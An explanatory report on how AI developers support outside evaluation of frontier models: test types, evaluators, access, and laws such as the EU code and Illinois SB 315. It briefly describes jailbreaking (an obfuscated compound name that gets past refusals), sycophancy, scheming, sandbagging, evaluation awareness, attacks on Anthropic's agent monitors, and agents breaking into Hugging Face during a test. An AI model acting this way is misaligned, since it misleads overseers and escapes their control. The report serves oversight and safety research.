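# How AI developers support independent evaluation of their models

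## What outside evaluation of AI models is

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do or how it behaves. The tester gives the model questions, tasks or staged situations, then records and scores its responses. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, run these tests on their own products before release. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Testing by the developer is called in-house evaluation. In outside evaluation, or third-party evaluation, an organisation that neither developed the model nor belongs to its developer runs the tests or reviews the developer's own testing.

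The results matter because developers base decisions on them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the usual process. A company names in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It then checks each new model for those abilities and adds safeguards if it finds one. The Forum's later report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says the company also tests those safeguards before deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

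### What the tests measure

A capability test measures how well a model performs some task, usually one that would help an attacker or let the model work without human direction. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that says it studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them, runs a well-known example. It estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out the model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, has a test of virology skills. OpenAI names both tests in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) as supplements to its own.

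Safeguard testers assume that a model could help with something harmful and check whether its protections stop it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters around the models. Testers act as attackers. They might ask for instructions for making a toxic compound, write the compound's name in an unusual notation when the model refuses, and then keep pressing over a long conversation. A method that gets past the protections is called a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum reports that such testing often shows that the training is shallow and the harmful ability is still accessible.

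Alignment tests look at whether a model does what its developers and users intend when it could do something else. A simple one checks for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The tester confidently states a wrong opinion and sees whether the model agrees. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests of this kind that they had run on each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, both companies' models were sycophantic to some degree. Apollo Research, which specialises in alignment testing, looks for a more serious fault called scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. One version of the question, set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control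 them, or to control their successors.

### The terms that testers use

A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability or because the tester did not manage to bring it out. Elicitation is the work of ruling out the second explanation through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. This work has become harder as models have taken on longer tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recalls that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would. An agent that works for hours with a web browser and a code editor needs a much more elaborate set-up to produce a meaningful score. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government institutes, singles out elicitation as a subject on which outside evaluators need more specific guidance.

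Refusals also make it hard to measure what a model can do. If a model declines to plan a cyberattack, the tester learns about its safeguards but very little about its skill. Developers therefore make a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. OpenAI gave one to a panel of biology experts, who tried their own scenarios from start to finish and judged how much the answers would help a novice compared with someone as experienced as themselves. A high score on such a version indicates what a person could do after removing the safeguards, not what an ordinary customer would encounter. OpenAI (2026) makes the same point about cyber tests with lowered safeguards. OpenAI has therefore had outside testers in biology and cybersecurity examine models both with and without the safeguards.

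A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at a given point in its training. Outside testers often start on an early checkpoint because the developer has not finished the final model. The early checkpoint and the final model can differ in ability and behaviour. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), in answer to a survey, that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and then the versions it was considering for launch.

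The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Ordinary users often see only a summary of it, or nothing. It can show testers whether a model gave a wrong answer because it could not do the task or because it chose to do it badly, which the answer alone does not reveal. Deliberate underperformance in a test is called sandbagging, and much of what researchers know about it comes from reading chains of thought, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, which may change how the model behaves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in an open statement that models were becoming so aware of their situation that developers were losing the ability to evaluate them in settings the models take to be unobserved.

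The public usually learns the results of outside evaluations from a system card, the report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests that the developer publishes with it. The developer writes the card and summarises the evaluators' findings in it, often without much detail on their methods. Some evaluators publish their full reports separately.

### Who does the testing

The developer's own staff know the model best, but they have a conflict of interest because they are testing their employer's product. They can use the model's training history, all its checkpoints and whatever computing power the company will spare. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers have substantially more context and expertise than others.

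Contractors and commercial partners are outside the developer but do business with it. Some only extend the developer's own testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes specialists who design a test in a field that the developer's staff do not know, or who add capacity at busy times, without judging any safety claim. Others have a larger role, such as the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named in September 2026 as an evaluator that would work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two firms already run a joint business group. Accenture is a third party by any ordinary definition, but its independence is open to question. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms in its position should not have other significant business with the developers they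 assess.

An evaluator is independent if it can reach an unwelcome conclusion without putting its own interests at risk. Accepting a fee does not by itself rule this out. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never makes payment conditional on the result, and says that some decline it. Irregular, a security company formerly named Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking abilities commercially and published its own assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed the assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies and from donors who work at the leading ones. Other independent evaluators include SecureBio and Transluce, a research nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems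 and builds tools for doing so.

Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs evaluations to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is its American counterpart. Both tested o3 before its release. US CAISI tested its cyber and biological capabilities, and UK AISI tested its cyber and chemical capabilities, among others. Government testers do not need payment from the developer, and they are well placed to run tests that involve classified knowledge. However, their official status does not guarantee them better conditions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet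 4.5, as did Apollo Research.

Rival developers fit none of these groups neatly. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, each was an outside evaluator with ample expertise and an obvious commercial interest.

Some outside evaluators review a developer's tests rather than run their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI estimated what a malicious user could achieve with it by retraining copies to be as dangerous as possible. Few organisations other than the large developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI instead asked outsiders to examine its method and results, changed the procedure in response, and published its reasons for rejecting the remaining recommendations. This kind of review can catch a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers still rely on the developer to have carried it out correctly.

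*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "audit" for rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information and recognised standards to measure against. None of the evaluations described above meets that definition, and even the best current assessments lack features that are normal in older industries.

### A short history

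OpenAI began to support outside tests on early checkpoints with GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. One group of testers came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team became the separate organisation METR that December. ARC acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require it to experiment on the final version of the model and do its own fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). *Clarifying METR's auditing role* later quoted this passage to counter the impression that anyone had audited GPT-4.

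Government testing followed within months. The British institute has built up its evaluation team since November 2023, as it recounts in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Under the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, companies that sign the code should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. The code does not specify what is appropriate in practice, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper largely to do so. Their scale runs from black-box access, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, through grey-box access to some internal signals, to white-box access to the model's full internals.

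A model can do damage inside the company that builds it before any customer uses it, and by 2026 METR was examining developers' internal arrangements as well as their products. In March, a METR staff member published the results of three weeks spent attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The attacks revealed several new weaknesses. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their offices with internal systems, documents and staff, an arrangement known as embedded assessment. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give a METR team this access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the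 internal workings of models, as participants. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported immediate complaints from some researchers that OpenAI's version was narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Why the evaluator depends on the developer

Outsiders can test a company's unreleased model only if the company gives them access. For example, for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a second version without the usual guardrails, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the software around the model, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR disclosed all this at the top of its report. Readers can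 therefore discount the findings, but they cannot tell what a less constrained report would have contained.

Evaluators also depend on developers for information and money. They often receive few technical details about a model, and Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators frequently cannot verify the details they get. Even an organisation that takes no fee needs to run the models, which is expensive. METR uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses, and it has acknowledged that this benefit, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

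The developer has a stake in the outcome, because a finding that a model is dangerous can lead to costly safeguards or a postponed release. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluation and say how extensive it must be. NPR found no such law in force in September 2026.

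A developer can test its model carefully and still fail to convince anyone, because much of the evidence is secret for commercial or security reasons. Apollo Research argues that an outsider can resolve this by inspecting the secret material and reporting only the conclusion, and Anthropic gives much the same reason for its own programme. This works only if the public believes that the evaluator was free to report bad news, which gives evaluators some leverage over the terms of their work. There are signs that they have used it. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had become more open in them, after both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

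## Deciding when to bring in outside evaluators

Before a developer releases a new model publicly, or lets its own staff and automated agents use the model widely, it has to decide whether to bring in outside evaluators and what they should do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls the risks of internal use a high priority, because developers increasingly rely on their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and for parts of their own research.

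Outside testers have not always finished before a developer deploys a model internally. The Future of Life Institute, comparing eight developers in late 2025, recorded that OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 ended after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. The testers' findings could still affect the public release, but they came too late for the first weeks or months of internal use. xAI reported that outsiders had finished testing Grok 4 before its internal deployment, but did not name them. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

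### Three forms of outside work

In November 2025 OpenAI divided its work with outside assessors into independent evaluation, review of its own methods, and probing by subject experts.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about a particular capability. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged independent tests of how well the model could work alone on long tasks, whether it would scheme or undermine oversight, how feasible its plans for laboratory work were, and how well it could attack computer systems. The main argument for this form is that outsiders use different methods, while a developer that repeats its own test will probably repeat its own mistakes. OpenAI says it invites outside evaluators partly to guard against self-confirmation. The Frontier Model Forum adds that confidence in a result grows when several teams reach it using different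 methods. Independent evaluation is also the most demanding form. The Forum warns that outsiders' methods vary in quality, that few people combine knowledge of a dangerous field with skill in elicitation, and that new tests take a long time to develop.

Methods reviewers read the developer's test designs, scoring rules and statistics, and judge whether the tests measure what the developer claims. A biology test meant to measure someone's ability to make a weapon might only measure general knowledge of microbes. A hacking exercise might reward skill at puzzles that has little to do with attacking real systems. A test can also be too easy to give any warning, or so hard that a model fails it while already posing a risk. The Forum considers this work most valuable early on, when the developer can still change the design. However, a reviewer who only reads the design will miss a software bug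 that appears when the test runs.

The Forum describes two ways of checking a developer's work that OpenAI's division leaves out. In a replication, outsiders run the developer's tests again with the same prompts and scoring. They usually repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This can uncover bugs and reveal that a small change in a prompt's wording changes the score. In a holistic review, outsiders check the developer's whole argument from the test results to the decision to release. One mistake they look for is treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none.

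Subject experts use the model on realistic tasks from their own field, then fill in a structured survey. This differs from red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. OpenAI's biology panel tried ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and reported where a model gave useful help with individual steps and where it gave only a summary. A fixed set of test questions cannot easily capture that distinction. OpenAI considered the panel's survey answers when it decided to release both products. However, no novices took part, so the experts estimated what a novice could do with the model's answers, and experts may misjudge which steps a beginner would find difficult.

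### Why OpenAI chose a methods review for gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to publish the parameters of gpt-oss. A company can add a filter to a model it runs on its own computers, or withdraw the model, but it can't do this to copies on other people's machines. Anyone with a copy can also train it further, so testing only the model as released would have understated the danger. OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss itself, a procedure called adversarial fine-tuning, to learn whether a malicious user could bring it to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, as defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

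OpenAI decided against independent evaluation, even though the release could not be reversed, because few outsiders had the means to repeat the retraining. An outside team with a small budget would probably have produced a less dangerous model than a well-funded attacker could, so a reassuring score would have reflected the team's budget more than the model's risk.

OpenAI gave the assessors records of the test runs and details of its training method, and collected structured recommendations from them over several weeks. Its research paper and the system card list the recommendations it accepted.

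The argument from scarce equipment is convincing for the training but less so for the tests that follow, because outsiders need much less computing power to test a dangerous version the developer has already made than to recreate it. The developer could lend them the retrained copy under strict security and ask methods reviewers to concentrate on the training. OpenAI hopes to use methods review again where outsiders cannot practically run a test or where no outside test exists yet. Both reasons are sensible, but the developer usually decides what is practical, so it ought to publish its reasoning when it chooses review over independent testing.

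### The developers' own criteria

The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires extra protection. Small measurement errors matter most there because they can change the developer's decision. The Forum thinks a targeted check of the developer's own tests may be enough for a model far below every threshold, but it recommends adding tests that outsiders design when a model is near or beyond one.

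New kinds of safeguards are another reason to involve outsiders. Developers have little experience of how they fail, and their staff may try only the attacks they had in mind when they built them. The Forum suggests matching the attack to the planned release. If only a few customers will have the model, testers should imitate sophisticated attackers who are willing to spend a lot of effort. If anyone will be able to use the model, testers should also find out what an unskilled but persistent user could achieve.

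The Forum also recommends outside evaluators for highly specialised or classified subjects, where a developer may lack both the data and the expertise. Without outside help, the developer would often run a poor test or none at all.

Like the tests they supplement, these criteria depend on how well the developer elicits a model's abilities, because it uses its own evaluations to judge how close the model is to a threshold. If its staff elicit those abilities badly, the model will appear to be safely below the threshold, and the developer will lose its main reason for inviting outsiders when it most needs them. The Forum also accepts that a sufficiently independent team within the company can carry out open-ended assessments, but even a very good internal team still works for the developer. The Forum presents all of this as a description of what its members do or are considering, so the criteria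 do not bind anyone.

The companies' published safety policies leave similar room for judgement, as passages collected by Charnock and colleagues show. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for evaluations by its own staff and by external parties "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the same phrase for external evaluations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with third parties "when available and feasible".

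"As appropriate" leaves the decision to the company. The company also influences whether outside testing is "available and feasible", although that wording sounds more factual. It can look for evaluators months ahead or in the last week, and it can set a release date that makes a proper test impossible. Neither phrase specifies a capability level at which outside testing becomes compulsory. A stricter policy would name that level and commit the company to publicly explaining any decision to proceed without outside evaluators.

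### The European duty to have models tested

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves (Appendix 3.5). The code always treats four risks as systemic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories may have to give these evaluators access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

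Signing the code is voluntary. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting describe the code as a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. They assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would fall under the obligations for the most advanced models. The Act is binding, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it requires those companies to mitigate the risks from their models. A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the Act, but it has not agreed to do so by following Appendix 3.5.

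The duty's timing limits its effect on internal deployment. Signatories must complete the full risk assessment, including the outside tests, at least before they place a model on the market, and they must repeat it under certain later conditions. During development they need only run lighter tests at points that they choose and justify themselves, and these tests do not have to meet the standards in the code's appendix on evaluations. A company can therefore use a new model internally before any outsider has examined it.

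There are two exemptions. One covers a model that is as safe as, or safer than, a "safe reference model". To serve as a reference, a model must have passed the full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the code presumes for the developer's own models, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then satisfy three conditions:

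- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks. The developer may disregard negligible differences, and minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that the risk has grown.

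The developer can make this comparison without outside help, although it must allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. In some cases no outsider will have tested either model, since a model that was on the market before July 2025 can be a reference regardless of who tested it. The code still seems to keep risk from building up over many small updates, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment apparently cannot become the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

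The other exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator, which can happen in such a small field. The developer must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then proceed without one, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code does not specify how much weight to give that uncertainty. The exemption is still stricter than "when available and feasible", because the developer cannot simply assert that nobody was available.

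### American laws on audits and disclosure

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first American law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each company must undergo an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

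Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's required third-party audit as a check on compliance with the Act's framework requirements, under which each large developer must publish and follow a safety policy. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor could do all this without testing the model, although the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* suggests that auditors will examine the models themselves.

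The audit could nevertheless lead to more outside testing. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. If a company promises outside tests above a stated threshold and then skips them, the auditor can report a deviation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the company only promises outside tests "as appropriate", the auditor will have little to compare its conduct with. Companies may therefore prefer vague promises, although critics can more easily notice the vagueness once the framework is public.

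The Act also requires a large developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must cover how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, so a developer can start outside tests before it publishes the report. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Latham & Watkins list no requirement that outsiders carry out those assessments.

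California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to describe how they use third parties. Neither requires an audit, and Latham & Watkins regards the description as a commitment that each company defines for itself.

Two further California bills became law on 9 September 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in the risks of AI. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require developers to hire one or undergo an audit. An audit could still help them in court, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive. The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Its main provisions, set out in CalMatters'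 *AB 1405* (2026), are a public register, standards of independence, and a ban on unregistered persons carrying out the kinds of audit the law covers.

Latham & Watkins reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. A binding federal standard could affect the Illinois audit, because the state may accept compliance with federal rules that it considers substantially equivalent.

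| Measure | Role of outsiders | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 3.5 | Test the model, unless an exemption applies | Published July 2025; covers signatories only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit the developer's compliance every year | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| California Transparency in Frontier AI Act | No compulsory role; the developer describes how it uses them | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
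| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory role; the developer describes how it uses them | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Optional assessments by designated organisations | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No duty on developers to hire them; auditors must register | Enacted; registration rule starts 1 January 2029 |
| Federal executive order | Voluntary government review of new models | Signed June 2026 |
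| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Agreed September 2026 |

Of these measures, only the EU code requires developers to let independent outsiders test a model, and it binds only those that have signed it. Other developers decide under their own policies.

### Applying the criteria to two cases

Suppose one developer has a minor update that answers faster, keeps the same safeguards and scores the same as its predecessor, which was far below every threshold. Another developer has a much more capable model. In the developer's own tests, the model exceeds the threshold for cybersecurity and comes close to the one for biology. The developer has built new filters for it and wants its staff to use it for two months before the public release.

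The table combines the Forum's criteria with the European rules. The entries on timing and publication go further than either and are recommendations.

| Question | Minor update | Large jump in capability |
|---|---|---|
| How close is the model to a threshold? | As far below as its predecessor | Above it in cybersecurity, close to it in biology |
| Are the safeguards new? | No | Yes, and no outsider has attacked them |
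| Does testing need specialised or classified knowledge? | No more than before | Yes, probably including government testers |
| Does the EU code require outside tests? | No, if the model meets all the conditions for a comparably safe model | Yes, unless an early and genuine search finds no evaluator |
| Which outside work fits? | A targeted check of the comparison with the predecessor | Independent evaluation with and without safeguards, attacks on the new filters, and expert probing in biology; methods review for experiments that outsiders cannot run |
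| When should it happen? | Before release | Methods review during test design; first independent tests before broad internal use; further tests on the release version |
| What should the developer publish? | Its reasons for treating the update as minor | The extent of the outside work and the reasons for any gap |

Many real updates will be harder to classify, such as a small update to a model that is already above a threshold. The Forum's criteria depend on how capable a model is, so they still favour outside testing. The European exemption depends on how much has changed since the reference model, so the developer may be able to skip it. The Forum's approach seems safer, because further training can weaken a model's refusals without changing its benchmark scores, and only differences that the developer knows about or could reasonably foresee count under the exemption. Having outsiders attack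 the safeguards for a few days would address that risk and cost much less than a full evaluation.

The developer also decides which column its model belongs in. The Forum suggests that outsiders repeat the specific tests that put a model narrowly below a threshold. The same check would work for an update that a developer calls minor. An outside team could run a sample of the benchmarks on the old and new versions and compare the scores before the developer relies on the exemption.

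## Finding a qualified evaluator when few exist

Developers that want outside evaluation have few qualified evaluators to choose from. The shortage also weakens the EU code's testing duty, because the code excuses a company that has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

### What qualifies an evaluator

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic looks for expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. The last two depend more on the contract than on the candidate, because a developer can withhold access and publication rights from even the best evaluator. The candidate needs knowledge of the risk, skill at elicitation, good security, independence, and staff who can get clearance for secret material.

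*Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialist knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of this, so the paper suggests that a lead auditor hire the missing specialists as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole result. A developer can judge an evaluator's expertise from its published work, but should also ask who will be on the team, because the people who did that work may be busy elsewhere.

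Skill at elicitation is harder to judge from published work. To test it, the developer could give the candidate an older model whose abilities it has already measured thoroughly and see how many the candidate finds. The developer could also slip in a faulty test. Anthropic expects evaluators to notice when an evaluation fails, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned. A regulator without models of its own could have two evaluators examine the same model under the same conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes agreement between auditors as one measure of quality, though two teams with similar methods may agree because they have missed the same thing.

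An evaluator with access to unreleased models is also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models, and that attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. It investigated with security consultants and believes that nobody reached sensitive information. A developer can ask candidates for their history of security incidents and the results of an independent attempt to break into their systems. A small organisation may have a clean record only because it failed to notice an attack.

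To check independence, a developer or regulator needs to know who funds the evaluator, what other business it does with AI companies and what shares its staff own. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds less obvious ties, such as bonuses linked to an AI company's performance and the prospect of a job there. A public register of these interests would let outsiders check them too.

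Only a government can clear someone to see classified information, so a developer that expects to need cleared staff should ask early who holds a clearance and from which country. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical details, which can rule out part of an international team. If no private evaluator has staff who meet these requirements, a government institute may be the only choice for the restricted part of the work.

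### Who can do the work

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred full-time staff on frontier AI safety. The estimate includes no separate figures for SecureBio, Irregular or Transluce. The table lists well-known evaluators by field. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well models resist jailbreaks.

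| Main field | Organisation | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous work, loss of control | METR | Fewer than 50 full-time (October 2026) | About $71 million in commitments over six months (August 2026) |
| Scheming and deception | Apollo Research | About 15–20 | – |
| Biology | SecureBio | – | – |
| Cybersecurity | Irregular | – | – |
| Model behaviour, including tests of internals | Transluce | – | – |
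| Safeguards | FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Haize Labs | – | FAR.AI: a $500,000 grant for tests of manipulation |
| Several, including cyber and chemical risks | UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |
| Several, including cyber and biological risks | US CAISI | – | "Substantially fewer resources" than UK AISI |

METR has grown quickly by the standards of the field. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, published after METR became a separate organisation in December 2023, reported that it had 20 employees. In 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC's report on its tax filing. METR's *November 2025 progress report* said it was seeking about $5 million for each of three lines of work. By August 2026 it had raised $71 million. Commitments may cover several years, so this sum is not directly comparable with its 2024 income.

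Some of the growth in AI evaluation adds little capacity for safety testing. Vals AI, a start-up, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. It builds benchmarks that measure how well models perform tasks in particular industries, and its staff would need different skills to test whether models scheme or help users with weapons.

### How many teams the work would take

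As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that developers release 20 frontier models a year and that each model needs testing in four risk areas, with one team spending three weeks on each area. That makes 20 × 4 × 3 = 240 team-weeks of work a year. Five teams that each test for 48 weeks a year could just complete it, with no time to spare for late models, repeated tests or the development of new tests.

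Five teams would be too few in practice because a biology team cannot take over a test of hacking skills. Each of the four areas needs 60 team-weeks of work, which is one and a quarter teams, so each would need two teams, or eight in total. Developers also tend not to space their launches evenly. If three of them needed tests in the same three weeks, each area would need three teams, or twelve in total. With six people per team, that would take 72 people, a large share of a field of a few hundred who also do research and review safety policies.

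Placing evaluators inside companies takes more people because each team stays with one developer. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR team inside Anthropic has six members. Placing a team of that size in each of five companies for each of three risk areas would require 90 people (6 × 5 × 3), about twice METR's entire staff.

Even that may be an underestimate. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports and test results. Krell works for a security vendor and offers no measurements, but the volume of reading is a real problem for anyone who must also design tests.

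Money looks like less of a constraint than the supply of qualified evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* divides audits into four assurance levels and estimates that one at the first level, which matches the best current practice, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, 20 audits would cost $6 million to $12 million. A second-level audit, in which the auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements, might cost $1 million or more. Continuous work at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper calls these estimates very uncertain, but they suggest that developers could easily afford first-level audits.

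### Shortfalls other than numbers

*Frontier AI Auditing* also compares outside assessment as it stood in January 2026 with the kind it advocates. This table condenses the comparison.

| Aspect | January 2026 | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent; details depend on each agreement | Standard, rigorous public reports with reasons for any redactions |
| Access | Mostly what the public has; a few pilots go deeper | Comparable to that of trusted internal engineers, in secure environments |
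| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least as high as in other safety-critical fields |
| Standardisation | Emerging norms and one-off contracts | Clear professional norms, with incentives to follow them |
| Monitoring | Single snapshots that may soon be out of date | Continuous, with assurance downgraded when the system changes |
| Scope | Mainly what the model can do | The whole organisation, including its security and governance |
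| Scale | A few developers take part voluntarily | All frontier developers take part |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on the company's goodwill | Access and finances are secure whatever the findings |
| Maturity of the field | A few specialised private evaluators and government agencies | Many public and private evaluators who work out best practice together |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic has since gone well beyond the access described in the middle column, but it involves only one evaluator and one company. More staff would improve the rigour and scale of outside testing but would do much less for access and independence, because developers set the terms for both.

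### Why there are so few

Evaluators recruit from the same small group of researchers as the AI companies, which can pay more. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that government agencies cannot match private salaries, and nonprofits have a similar problem. Some researchers do leave AI companies to work on evaluation. Beth Barnes, for example, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI before founding METR. But former employees often hold shares that are hard to sell at short notice because the companies are not publicly traded, so strict independence rules exclude some of the people who know most about the work. The paper suggests letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit.

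Funding is also unstable. Koivula and Tlaie call it "brittle", because many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess. A nonprofit that refuses money from those companies has to rely on grants, which often pay for a single project. This makes it difficult to offer researchers the permanent jobs that AI companies can offer.

Security costs a small organisation nearly as much as a large one. A team of ten that handles an unreleased model attracts the same attackers as a team of a hundred, but has a smaller budget for consultants, monitoring and protected computers.

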